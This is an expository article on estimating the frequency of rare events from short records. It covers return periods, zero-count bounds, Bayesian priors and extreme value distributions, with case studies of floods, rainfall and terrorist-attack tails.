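# Estimating the frequency of rare events from records much shorter than their return period

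## Return periods and what a short record can show

Some dangerous events happen centuries or millennia apart, but the instruments that measure them have run for only decades. Hydrologists, seismologists and reactor safety engineers have long had to estimate the frequency of such events from these short records. The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence, where severe incidents have been few and the period of observation is short. The methods differ by field, but they share some simple arithmetic based on the number of events and the years of observation.

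The July 2021 flood on the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany, shows how hard it is to estimate a return period from a short record. The flood killed 134 people in the valley and destroyed the gauge at Altenahr before the water peaked. A later reconstruction from high-water marks put the peak at 1,000 to 1,200 cubic metres per second. In *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, a family of curves for yearly maxima, to the 74 yearly peak flows from 1946 to 2019. The fitted curve gave a flood like that of 2021 a return period of more than 100 million years. When they added five floods from between 1804 and 1920, with peaks reconstructed from old flood marks, the estimate fell to about 8,600 years, with a 90% range from 2,600 to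 58,700.

Even a return period of 8,600 years is hard to reconcile with the flood of 1804, which was about as large as that of 2021. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the valley's extreme floods arise from different processes than its ordinary ones. If so, fitting a single curve to both makes the extreme floods look rarer than they are. The 74 years of measurements were sound, but they contained no flood of that size, and a record without one is compatible with a very wide range of frequencies.

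### Terms and basic arithmetic

The return period of an event is the average time between events of at least that size. Its reciprocal is the annual probability, so a 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The return level is the size that corresponds to a given return period. For example, a river reaches or exceeds its 100-year return level once in 100 years on average. The United States government adopted the 1% flood in the 1960s as the basis of its flood insurance programme. Hydrologists have been explaining ever since that another 100-year flood can come within a century of the last, and the US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, now encourages people to speak of annual probabilities instead.

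The chance of meeting such an event over several years follows directly. If the return period is T years, the chance of escaping in one year is 1 − 1/T. The chance of escaping n years running, if the years are independent, is (1 − 1/T)^n. The chance of at least one event in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n.

A house on the edge of the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage and a 63% chance over a century. A 74-year record like that of the Ahr has a 7% chance of containing a 1,000-year flood.

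The n in the formula counts exposure, the recorded amount of opportunity for an event. Exposure is measured in years for a river, but for other hazards it may be measured in reactor-years, patients treated or queries to an AI model, and exposure from several places can be added together. *Estimating 10000-year return values from short time series* (Van den Brink and Können, 2009) combined 1,379 independent European and North African rainfall records into 56,261 years of exposure. The most exceptional event in them, a day of 249.9 millimetres at Meknes in Morocco in 1977, had an estimated return period of 584,500 years. By the formula above, an event that rare has an almost 10% chance of appearing somewhere in 56,261 years of exposure, so the estimate is less absurd than it looks for a single rain gauge.

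Return-period estimates assume that every measurement comes from the same distribution and that the measurements are independent of one another (Matsinos, 2024, *Extreme-value Statistics*). Stationarity, the assumption that the process does not change over time, fails on a river when somebody builds a dam, a town paves over its fields or the climate shifts. Independence fails when one cause lasts through several observations, as when a week of still weather affects daily pollution levels.

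The simplest model that satisfies both assumptions is the Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate λ. Over an exposure t, the expected number of events is λt, and the chance of seeing exactly k is e^(−λt)(λt)^k / k!. The chance of seeing none is e^(−λt), which for rare events is almost the same as the (1 − 1/T)^n above, with λ = 1/T. The process is memoryless, so a flood last year does not change the chance of a flood this year.

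### Records with no events, one or two

The obvious estimate of a rate is the count divided by the exposure, k/t. When the count is zero, so is the estimate, and nobody should believe it. A better use of an empty record is to find the highest rate that could plausibly have produced it. Suppose that "plausibly" means with a chance of at least 5%. The limit is then the rate at which

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so that λt = ln 20 = 2.996.

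The upper 95% limit on the rate is thus about 3/t, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule also holds for n separate trials, with n in place of t. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting zero deaths or complications in a series of operations. They gave the maximum risk as 3/n for n above 30.

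For the 74 years at Altenahr, the limit is 3/74, or about 4% a year. From the count alone, a hydrologist in 2019 could have said that a flood of more than 1,000 cubic metres per second had a return period of at least about 25 years. Return periods of 8,600 years and 100 million years both meet that condition. Raising the minimum to 1,000 years by the same method would take 3,000 years of measurements without such a flood. As a rough guide, a record without the event rules out return periods shorter than a third of its length but sets no upper limit on them.

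*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises another objection to the rule, that its pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several bounds. If a machine can fail in ten ways, none of which has happened in t years, the ten separate bounds of 3/t add up to 30/t. But the machine as a whole has also gone t years without a failure, so applying the rule to the whole machine gives a bound of only 3/t.

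Once events have occurred, the same reasoning gives both an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit is the expected count at which the chance of seeing k events or fewer is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the expected count at which the chance of seeing k or more is 2.5%. Dividing both by t gives rates. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* tabulates these exact limits. The right-hand column below gives the corresponding return periods for a record of 74 years.

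| Events seen | 95% limits on the expected count | Return period if t = 74 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 20 years or more, no upper limit |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 13 to about 2,900 years |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 10 to about 300 years |

The upper limit for zero events is 3.69 here instead of 3 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% beyond its upper end. The intervals in the other rows are strikingly wide. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower limit for one event and 30 times for two. Even for six events, with limits of 2.2 and 13.1, it is six times the lower limit.

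These intervals tend to be too wide. Because counts are whole numbers, no rule can give exactly 95% coverage at every possible rate, and the true coverage of the exact limits is always somewhat higher. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compares them with many alternatives and still recommends them, calling them Garwood intervals. He insists that a 95% interval means only that the procedure behind it captures the true rate in 95% of repetitions. The interval describes the observed count and does not assign a 95% probability to the true rate lying inside it. Assigning such a probability requires a view about the rate formed before the count.

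### Bringing in prior knowledge

Bayesian statistics supplies such a view in the form of a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and then updates it with the data. For Poisson counts the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, α and β. After k events in an exposure t, the updated distribution is again a gamma, with parameters α + k and β + t, and its mean is

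(α + k) / (β + t).

The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of α events in β years added to the real one. The resulting estimate is a weighted average of the prior's mean, α/β, and the plain estimate, k/t, which gets more weight as the real record gets longer.

*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) applies this to a four-year record of sudden shutdowns of power stations and cables on an electricity grid. For a source with no recorded shutdowns, the plain estimate is zero, which would drop the source from the risk calculation however large it was. The paper uses a separate prior for each type of technology, so a wind farm with no shutdowns gets a rate above zero, based almost entirely on the prior. The IFA interconnector had 53 shutdowns, so its estimate depends mainly on the data.

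Analysts who want to keep their opinions out of an estimate often use a prior meant to express ignorance, but there are several such priors. A uniform prior on the yearly probability, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives Laplace's rule of succession. If k of n years had an event, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Harold Jeffreys proposed that the prior should give compatible answers whether one estimates the rate or the mean time between events, and *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) adopts his principle for that reason. For a Poisson rate λ, the principle gives a prior proportional to 1/√λ, and the estimate after k events in time t is (k + 0.5)/t.

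With a long list of events the choice hardly matters. With none or one it matters a great deal, as 74 years of record show when each estimated rate is turned into a return period:

| Prior | No events | One event |
|---|---|---|
| None (k/t) | infinite | 74 years |
| Laplace | 76 years | 38 years |
| Jeffreys | 148 years | 49 years |
| Gamma, α = 0.1, β = 100 years | 1,740 years | 158 years |
| Gamma, α = 1, β = 1,000 years | 1,074 years | 537 years |

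The last two priors have the same mean, one event in 1,000 years, and differ only in how concentrated they are around it. Laplace's and Jeffreys's estimates for a record with no events differ by a factor of two, although both priors are meant to express ignorance. The estimates in the column for no events range from 76 years to infinity, all from the same data.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, make the same point with a medical case. An old X-ray contrast agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. They instead used a prior with the old agent's risk as its mean and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper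 95% point was 0.11%. They conclude that priors meant to express ignorance are not really uninformative when the count is zero, and that analysts should state openly what they know beforehand.

That advice is sound but hard to follow, as their own prior shows. The beta distribution they fitted to those two judgments puts half its probability on risks below about two in a billion, which surely nobody believed of a drug whose predecessor harmed one patient in 670. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) describes how the prior can strongly influence the answer when the true probability is about 1/n or smaller, and how a prior with a sensible mean can still put nearly all its weight near zero. In one of its examples, the prior mean and the true probability were both one in 1,000, yet the resulting intervals contained the truth only about 10% of the time. The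 gamma prior with α = 0.1 in the table above has the same fault, which is why a single event moves its estimate so far, from 1,740 years to 158.

A cautious upper bound on one quantity can understate the danger in another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 negative results. The family's question was whether the result was false. If the false-positive rate is set at 3/13,000, the upper bound from the rule of three, the chance that the child had the disorder is 1.8%. If the rate is instead set at the mean of a considered prior, updated by the same 13,000 results, the chance is 5.3%, about three times as high.

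### Chance, ignorance and the timing of a record

These numbers are uncertain both because the true rate of floods is unknown and because floods would come at irregular intervals even if it were known. If a river's great floods were known to come at an average rate of one in 100 years, a 74-year record would still have a 48% chance of containing none, a 35% chance of containing one, and a 17% chance of containing two or more. On the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS found gaps of 4 to 28 years between "10-year" floods during 98 years of measurement. More data would not even out those gaps, because they come from chance variation in the process itself.

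A longer record does, however, reduce uncertainty about the true rate or return level. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS gives the 100-year flood a 90% range of 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second, or river levels of 20.6 to 22.85 feet. If the process is stationary, the river has one true 100-year level, and the range reflects hydrologists' uncertainty about what it is.

Someone deciding whether to build a house needs one figure that accounts for both the uncertainty in the rate and the chance timing of events. A predictive probability does this by averaging the chance of a future event over all the rates that remain possible. With Jeffreys's prior and an empty record of t years, the predictive probability of at least one event in the next s years is 1 − √(t/(t + s)). After 74 quiet years, the probability for the next 30 is 16%. Putting the best estimate of the rate, 0.5/74, into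 the Poisson formula would give 18%. The gap is small here, but it grows with the horizon and with the uncertainty in the rate.

This arithmetic doesn't account for why someone is looking at the record. The Ahr was studied because it flooded, and agencies usually commission a new analysis after a disaster. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn, 2020) works out how this affects the estimates. The estimate k/n, for k events in n years, is right on average if n is fixed in advance, but too high on average if the analyst waits for an event and then calculates it. For a flood with a true annual probability of 1%, an analyst who stops at the first flood and reports one divided by the number of years will report 4.7% on average.

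Barlow and colleagues use the example of the river Lune in north-west England, which has records from 1968. In December 2015 it reached 1,740 cubic metres per second, the highest flow ever measured on a British river. This was above the 1,000-year return level estimated from data up to 2014, but including the 2015 flood in the fit made it roughly a 200-year event. Leaving the flood out discards the most informative observation about large floods and makes the estimated return levels too low. For one simple distribution, Barlow and colleagues proved that including the last event always biases the estimates upward and excluding it always biases them downward. A correction has to account for the stopping rule. In the simulations in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, doing so substantially reduced the error in the 200-year return level.

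The choice of river can mislead in the same way as the choice of period. Out of 100 independent rivers with 74-year records, about seven should have had a 1,000-year flood, and investigators study those seven. A record can also begin because of a flood, as when a town installs a gauge or a chronicler starts writing after one. Hydrologists have a separate correction for that.

### Substitutes for a longer record

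Every practical method supplements a short record with other data or assumptions. The most common method is to assume that the largest values follow a known family of curves, such as the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, and to extrapolate from the fitted curve to levels beyond anything measured. Van den Brink and Können warn that the result depends strongly on the shape parameter, which sets how heavy the tail is and which short records determine poorly. For the Ahr, this extrapolation produced the estimate of 100 million years.

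Older traces extend the record backward. Matsinos cites 27 documented floods in the Netherlands since 838, and deposits left by rivers and faults go back much further. Evidence can also show that an event did not happen. For instance, a fragile rock formation that still stands suggests that no earthquake there has been strong enough to topple it, although the formations that did fall can no longer be counted. Records from other places can make up for a short local record if those places share the same hazard, as the pooled rain gauges did. Computer models can simulate thousands of years of plausible weather. In systems that people build, engineers can study lesser failures and near misses, called precursors, and estimate how often one would develop into the severe event.

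## Extrapolating from measurements alone

Engineers who design a dam spillway for the 10,000-year storm rarely have more than 50 years of rainfall measurements. Extreme value theory lets them extrapolate beyond such a record, using theorems about how the largest values in long samples behave. In *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, Coles (2001) accepts that extrapolating to levels nobody has observed takes "a leap of faith", but argues that engineers have to extrapolate somehow and that no rival method has a better justification.

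### The largest value in each year

The oldest approach is to divide a long series of measurements into blocks of equal length, usually years, and keep only the largest value in each. Let F(z) be the chance that one day's rainfall is at most z. If the days are independent, the chance that the wettest of n days brings at most z is F(z)^n. But F has to be estimated from data, and errors too small to notice in F become large in F^n. For example, a curve fitted to ordinary days looks the same whether the daily chance of exceeding a given level is 1 or 2 in 10,000, but the yearly chance is 3.6% in the first case and 7% in the second.

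The extremal types theorem gets round this by describing F^n directly. As n grows the maximum drifts upward, so mathematicians subtract a number b_n from it and divide by a number a_n to hold it in place. If some choice of these numbers makes the distribution of the rescaled maximum settle towards a limit other than a single fixed value, that limit has to be a GEV distribution, whatever F was:

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

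Here G(z) is the chance that a block's maximum is at most z. The location μ sets where typical maxima lie, the scale σ how widely they vary, and the shape ξ how heavy the tail is. The formula holds wherever the square bracket is positive. When ξ is zero it becomes

G(z) = exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/σ]}.

Nobody needs to know a_n and b_n in practice, because they disappear into μ and σ, which the analyst estimates from the data anyway.

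Only GEV distributions keep their form when one takes the maximum of several blocks. A formula that is right for long blocks must have this property, because the largest value in a century is also the largest of 100 yearly maxima. *How long should a block be?* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the conversion between block lengths. If yearly maxima follow a GEV distribution with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ, the maxima of m-year blocks follow another with the same shape, scale σm^ξ and location μ + σ(m^ξ − 1)/ξ. A fit to 40 yearly maxima therefore determines a distribution for the largest value in 1,000 years.

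The sign of the shape parameter decides which of three kinds of tail the distribution has:

- If ξ is negative, the tail ends at an upper bound of μ − σ/ξ and larger values are impossible. Statisticians call this the Weibull type. The maxima of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 tend towards it, with ξ = −1.
- If ξ is zero, the tail thins out exponentially. Far out, each additional σ divides the chance of exceedance by about 2.7. This is the Gumbel type, and the maxima of normally or exponentially distributed values tend towards it.
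- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper bound. In this Fréchet type, the chance of exceeding a very high level z falls in proportion to z^(−1/ξ). Doubling the level divides the chance by 32 if ξ is 0.2, but only by 4 if ξ is 0.5.

Solving the formula for z gives the return level for a return period of T years:

z_T = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}.

For long return periods, the T-year level is close to μ + (σ/ξ)(T^ξ − 1), or to μ + σ ln T when ξ is zero (a Gumbel tail). With a Gumbel tail, the level therefore rises about as much from the 100-year to the 1,000-year event as from the 10-year to the 100-year event. When ξ is 0.2, each tenfold increase in T raises the level by about 1.6 times as much as the one before.

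The theorem describes a limit, whereas a year has only 365 days and far fewer storms. Short blocks supply many maxima, but the GEV distribution may describe them poorly, which biases the extrapolation. Longer blocks improve the approximation but leave fewer maxima, so the estimates vary more by chance. Belzile and Davison show the danger of short blocks with 921 winter days of wind measurements from Cheeseboro in southern California, where the strongest gust was 92 miles per hour. One-day blocks implied that the strongest gust in 50 years would be far above that. Blocks longer than two days gave more moderate forecasts that roughly agreed. Belzile and Davison recommend the shortest blocks that give stable results.

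### Peaks over a threshold

Yearly maxima waste data. The second-worst storm of a wet year may be bigger than the worst storm of a dry one, but an analysis of yearly maxima leaves it out. The alternative is to keep every value above some high threshold u. Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s that as the threshold rises, the excesses y = x − u tend to follow a generalized Pareto distribution. In this distribution the chance of an excess of at most y is

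H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or 1 − exp(−y/σ) when ξ is zero. The scale σ differs from that of the GEV distribution, but the shape ξ is the same. If N out of n daily values exceed u, the chance that a given day exceeds some higher level x is about

(N/n)[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

The first factor comes from counting and the second from the fitted curve.

Choosing the threshold involves the same trade between bias and variance as choosing the block length. A threshold set too low lets in many excesses from ordinary weather, to which the theorem does not apply, and one set too high leaves so few excesses that their chance variation dominates the fit. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above one threshold, it also holds above every higher threshold with the same ξ, and the average excess changes linearly with the threshold. Analysts therefore plot the estimated ξ and the average excess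 against the threshold, and look for the lowest threshold above which the estimate of ξ stays steady and the average excess is linear.

Extremes also tend to arrive together, as on successive days of one storm. To correct for this, analysts usually group exceedances within a few days of each other into one cluster and keep only the largest. Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, point out that a poorly chosen gap between clusters distorts the results just as a poorly chosen threshold does, and devise a test that checks both choices together.

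### How little decades of data reveal about the shape

Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, fitted a GEV distribution to 35 years of maximum daily rainfall at the airport of San Juan, Puerto Rico. They estimated a location of 68 millimetres, a scale of 31 and a shape of 0.24. The shape has a standard error of 0.20, which gives a usual 95% range of about −0.15 to 0.63. The table keeps their location and scale and changes only the shape.

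| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 130 mm | 170 mm | 200 mm |
| 0 | 140 mm | 210 mm | 280 mm |
| 0.24 | 160 mm | 330 mm | 610 mm |
| 0.63 | 220 mm | 910 mm | 3,820 mm |

The 10-year levels, which lie within the range of the data, differ by less than a factor of two, while the 1,000-year levels differ by a factor of 19. Nobody expects nearly four metres of rain in a day at San Juan, but that judgment comes from meteorology and cannot be made from 35 yearly maxima alone.

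Estimates of the shape become more precise only slowly as records lengthen. *On the appropriateness of the Gumbel distribution in modelling extreme rainfall* (Koutsoyiannis, 2003) gives a common estimator's variance as 0.5633/m for m years of maxima when the true shape is zero. The standard error is therefore 0.13 for 34 years and 0.09 for the 74 years measured on the Ahr, and reducing it to 0.02 would take 1,400 years. Errors are no smaller at real stations. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) reports a median standard error of about 0.14, even after removing the nearly 7% of stations whose fitted shape was 0.5 or more in either direction. The paper recommends a prior that favours plausible shapes. This narrows the range considerably, but part of the added precision comes from the analyst's assumptions rather than the snow measurements.

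Errors towards a bounded tail are especially serious because the fitted curve then assigns zero probability to events that can happen. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) describes a case from near Adelaide, Australia. A GEV distribution based on yearly maximum temperatures from 1940 to 2018, and adjusted for global warming, had a negative shape and therefore an upper bound. In December 2019 the temperature exceeded that bound by 0.3 degrees. The paper scored 5,400 such forecasts by the logarithm of the probability each assigned to the observed outcome. The total penalty was infinite for the GEV forecasts but finite for forecasts with the shape fixed at zero. A single observed event with a forecast probability of zero is enough to make the total infinite. The 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest also exceeded the upper bounds of curves based on earlier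 years.

### The habit of assuming a Gumbel tail

For half a century most hydrologists avoided the problem by setting the shape to zero, which gives the Gumbel distribution. Koutsoyiannis gives several reasons. The maxima of most distributions that hydrologists use for ordinary rainfall tend towards the Gumbel type. Two parameters are easier to estimate than three. A Gumbel distribution also appears as a straight line on suitably scaled paper, so an engineer can check the fit by eye. But if the true shape is positive, the Gumbel distribution underestimates the levels at long return periods, and dams designed to those levels will be too weak.

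The theoretical argument for habitually fitting a Gumbel distribution is weaker than it looks, because convergence to the Gumbel limit can be very slow. Koutsoyiannis found a clear departure from the limit even with a million values in each block, whereas a place has perhaps 10 to 100 storms a year. Until convergence is complete, a GEV distribution with a positive shape parameter can fit better than a Gumbel distribution, even though the limit has a shape parameter of zero.

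The argument also assumes that all storms come from one unchanging distribution. Suppose instead that storm sizes are exponential, which on its own would lead to a Gumbel tail, but that the rate of the exponential varies between seasons according to a gamma distribution with parameters τ and β. Averaged over all seasons, the chance that a storm exceeds y is then

(1 + y/β)^(−τ).

This is a heavy tail with a shape of 1/τ. Mixing many thin tails has produced a heavy one.

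Short records also often fail to show that a Gumbel tail is wrong. Koutsoyiannis had yearly maximum rainfall from Athens for the 136 years from 1860 to 1995, with an estimated shape parameter of 0.185. A test on the whole record clearly rejected a Gumbel tail. When he cut the record into four pieces of 34 years, the test failed to reject it in three of them. He then generated 1,000 artificial 34-year records from the fitted GEV distribution, so that a Gumbel tail was wrong by construction, and the test rejected it in only 241. We would therefore expect decades of satisfactory Gumbel fits even if rainfall had a heavy tail everywhere. At Athens the two distributions agree well at short return periods, but at 10,000 years, the standard for most Greek spillways, the Gumbel level is half the GEV level.

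### Lake Managua and Hurricane Mitch

In 1998 Hurricane Mitch sent about 4,031 million cubic metres of water into Lake Managua in Nicaragua, more than double the previous maximum, set by a tropical storm in 1982. The record of yearly maxima began in 1926 and was missing eight years. Nicaraguan analysts had found, in unpublished work, that a Gumbel distribution fitted the series badly, and had dropped the smaller values until the fit improved. Sisson and colleagues kept the smaller values, left out 1998, and asked what the earlier years implied about a volume as large as Mitch's. They fitted each distribution by maximum likelihood, which finds the single set of parameters that makes the data most probable, and by a Bayesian method.

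| Distribution and method | 100-year level (million m³) | Return period of Mitch's volume |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, maximum likelihood | 1,583 | 823,570 years |
| Gumbel, Bayesian | 1,584 | 343,042 years |
| GEV, maximum likelihood | 2,204 | 916 years |
| GEV, Bayesian | 2,574 | 311 years |

Allowing the shape to differ from zero shortened the return period by a factor of 900, but the Gumbel distribution fit the data almost as well. The estimated shape was 0.21 with a standard error of 0.11, and the log-likelihoods differed by only 2.2, just enough to reject a Gumbel tail at the conventional 5% level. With a slightly shorter record, an analyst could reasonably have kept the Gumbel distribution and estimated Mitch's return period at nearly a million years.

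The return period in the last row is shorter again because a Bayesian analysis gives a predictive probability, averaged over all the parameter values that remain plausible. Suppose, as a simplification, that the shape is equally likely to be 0.10, 0.21 or 0.32 (the best estimate and one standard error either side). With location and scale set to match the published return levels, Mitch's volume then has a return period of about 10,000, 920 or 250 years. The lakeside towns face a yearly probability, so that is what should be averaged. The three probabilities are roughly 0.01%, 0.11% and 0.40%, and their mean is 0.17%, or one year in about 580. Errors in the shape do not cancel out, because the heaviest tail contributes most of that mean and the lightest almost nothing. Uncertainty about the tail therefore makes a far-off extreme more probable than the best single estimate suggests.

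The size of this increase in probability depends on the prior. Sisson and colleagues used a prior that gave every value of the shape parameter equal weight, including values that few hydrologists would find plausible, and these raise the average. At San Juan the same method gave a 1,000-year daily rainfall of 1,404 millimetres, compared with 609 millimetres by maximum likelihood. Hydrologists told them that such levels were physically unrealistic. Sisson and colleagues then tried a GEV distribution cut off at a physical maximum, but advised against using one unless the maximum is known.

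For Managua, a return period of 311 years would give a 19% chance of at least one such flood in 65 years of record. The chance would be 7% with a return period of 916 years and less than 0.01% with the Gumbel estimate. The one flood is strong evidence against the Gumbel estimate, but it is not enough to show whether 311 or 916 years is closer to the truth, particularly since statisticians studied the lake because of that flood.

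### The Vargas rainfall of 1999

On 15 December 1999, after an unusually wet fortnight, 410 millimetres of rain fell at Maiquetía airport on the coast of Venezuela. The previous daily record was little more than a third of that. Floods and landslides in the state of Vargas killed around 30,000 people. Before the disaster, engineers had modelled the yearly maxima of daily rainfall with a Gumbel distribution, and the usual checks had shown nothing wrong with it.

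Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, went back to the earlier measurements to see whether a better analysis would have given warning. They changed the distribution, the treatment of uncertainty, the amount of data and the handling of seasons all at once. Sisson and colleagues later reported estimates, all excluding the 1999 event, that show the effect of each change.

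| Model | Return period of 410 mm |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, maximum likelihood | 17,600,000 years |
| GEV, yearly maxima, maximum likelihood | 4,280 years |
| GEV, yearly maxima, Bayesian | 660 years |
| Daily values over a threshold, one season, Bayesian | 260 years |
| The same with two seasons | 130 years |

The final model gives a predictive probability of about one third that such a day would occur within 50 years. Coles and Pericchi concluded that the disaster had been much more foreseeable than engineers had believed.

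They fitted their model to data from before the disaster, but they built it afterwards, knowing which event it had to make plausible. This makes the two-season structure open to suspicion, since it halved the return period. Sisson and colleagues tested it by letting the number of seasons vary. On the data before 1999, two seasons had a probability of 87%, three seasons 12%, and a single season almost zero. Averaging over the number of seasons left the return period at 130 years. This result answers the suspicion well, and the local climate does have a wet and a dry season. The largest single change was giving up the Gumbel tail, which required no hindsight.

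The choice of threshold is a more serious problem. Süveges and Davison took the rainy months from December to April, excluding December 1999, and fitted generalized Pareto distributions above two thresholds. With the threshold at the 97th percentile of daily rainfall, the shape parameter was 0.27 and the return period of 410 millimetres was about 600 years. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the shape parameter was −0.03 and the return period was 30 million years. Both fits looked acceptable. In theory, the generalized Pareto approximation improves as the threshold rises, so a careful analyst in 1998 might well have chosen the higher threshold and estimated 30 million years. Adding the 1999 storm to the data reduced the estimates to 65 and 300 years respectively.

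Süveges and Davison also object that Coles and Pericchi used every day above their threshold, although wet days come in runs. Treating a three-day storm as three independent observations makes the data look more informative than they are and can shift the estimate. This matters at Vargas, where heavy rain on the days before and after the peak contributed to the destruction. Even if wet days did not cluster, the true value could lie much further above the best estimate than below it. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) uses the same rainfall data to show that a conventional symmetric interval for the largest rainfall in 50 years could seriously understate the risk.

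The sensitivity to the threshold suggests that more than one kind of storm produced the rainfall, with a common, light-tailed kind dominating at one level and a rare, heavy-tailed kind producing the occasional huge value. *Dragon-kings* (2012) summarises a later study by Süveges and Davison, in which they allowed for clusters, sorted the rainfall since 1961 into three types and found that the 1999 storm differed in kind from most of the others. Persistent winds from a warm sea may have driven it against the coastal mountains, whereas local convection caused the other large falls. If so, the ordinary storms in the record reveal little about how often the catastrophic kind occurs. Choosing a different shape or threshold would not solve this problem, which may also affect the Ahr valley.

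### Several tails for one kind of event

Extreme value methods need only a list of sizes, so people also apply them to human-caused harm. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how likely an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 in New York had been. Their database held 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people. The deadliest remaining attack killed about 500.

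They drew attacks from this list at random, with replacement, until they had a new list of the same length. They fitted a tail to the attacks in the new list that killed at least ten people, then calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 or more. Repeating this 10,000 times and averaging the chances accounts for uncertainty in the parameters, much as a Bayesian average does.

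It does not account for uncertainty about the form of the tail, so they ran the whole procedure with three different forms:

| Tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

When they also estimated where the tail begins from the data, the power law gave 35%, with an interval from 18% to 67%. Statistical tests could not distinguish the power law from either alternative. Clauset and Woodard chose not to average the three forms into one figure for decision-makers, because an average can hide the differences between them and make the interval look too precise. Their main result is therefore a range, 11% to 35%. This range supports their main conclusion, that the attack was not a statistical outlier, but it would be a poor basis for pricing insurance.

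The power law here corresponds to a generalized Pareto shape of about 0.7, far heavier than any rainfall tail above. The other two forms have a limiting shape of zero, like the Gumbel distribution, but the probability of the attack under them is still 11% or 19% because they decline almost as slowly as a power law over the relevant range. A limiting shape of zero therefore doesn't rule out a substantial chance of an extreme event, and assuming a Gumbel distribution is a much stronger step than assuming only that the limiting shape is zero.

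Stationarity is also a less safe assumption for terrorism than for rainfall. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard therefore made forecasts for 2012 to 2021 under three assumptions about the number of attacks per year. With 400 attacks a year, the chance of another attack on the scale of the one in New York during the decade was 4% to 12%, depending on the tail model. The chance was 19% to 46% with 2,000 attacks a year and 64% to 94% with 10,000. The forecast depended more on the future number of attacks, which no tail model can predict, than on the choice of tail model.

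The estimate also depends on which attacks are grouped together. International attacks, in which the attackers and the target came from different countries, made up 12% of the list but had a much heavier tail. Analysing them alone gave a 48% chance of at least one attack of this size. A subset cannot be more likely to contain such an attack than the whole list, so the best estimates of 48% and 30% to 35% cannot all be right, although their intervals overlap. The calculation also assumes that governments remain as successful at preventing attacks as they were in the years the list covers.

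### When counting does better

Extrapolation is worth its risks only if it needs less data than waiting for the event and counting occurrences. *Data-driven estimation of tail probabilities under varying distributional assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2025) compares how many observations each method needs to come within 10% of the true probability 95% of the time. For an event of probability p, counting needs about 480/p observations. A one-in-a-million event would therefore take about 480 million observations, enough to see it several hundred times.

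An analyst who knows the family of the distribution can estimate the probability p of a rare event from far fewer observations than counting requires. For normal, exponential and simple Pareto distributions, the number needed grows only with the square of ln(1/p) or more slowly. But in simulations by Ahn and colleagues, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution took more observations than counting for probabilities of around one in a million and above, even when the data came from a generalized Pareto distribution. Researchers often apply extreme value methods to probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, where Ahn and colleagues suggest that counting may be the most reliable choice.

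When the data came from another heavy-tailed distribution, the results were worse. For a probability of about one in a million, the threshold method's estimate was not within 10% of the true value at any threshold tested, even with more than a billion observations. Assuming a familiar family of distributions is not safe either. For data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, the chance of exceeding 16.3 was about 4 in a million under a normal distribution and about 1,000 times higher under a generalized Pareto distribution.

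These results assume that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. The main simulations used a heavy tail with a shape parameter of 0.5, at which the variance becomes infinite, but the accompanying theory requires a value below 0.5. Ahn and colleagues estimated the shape with a version of the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in the sample, and other estimators might need fewer observations. An accuracy of 10% is also a strict requirement in a field where estimates of one event's return period can range from 130 years to 17 million years. Extrapolating might still help someone who needs only the right order of magnitude.

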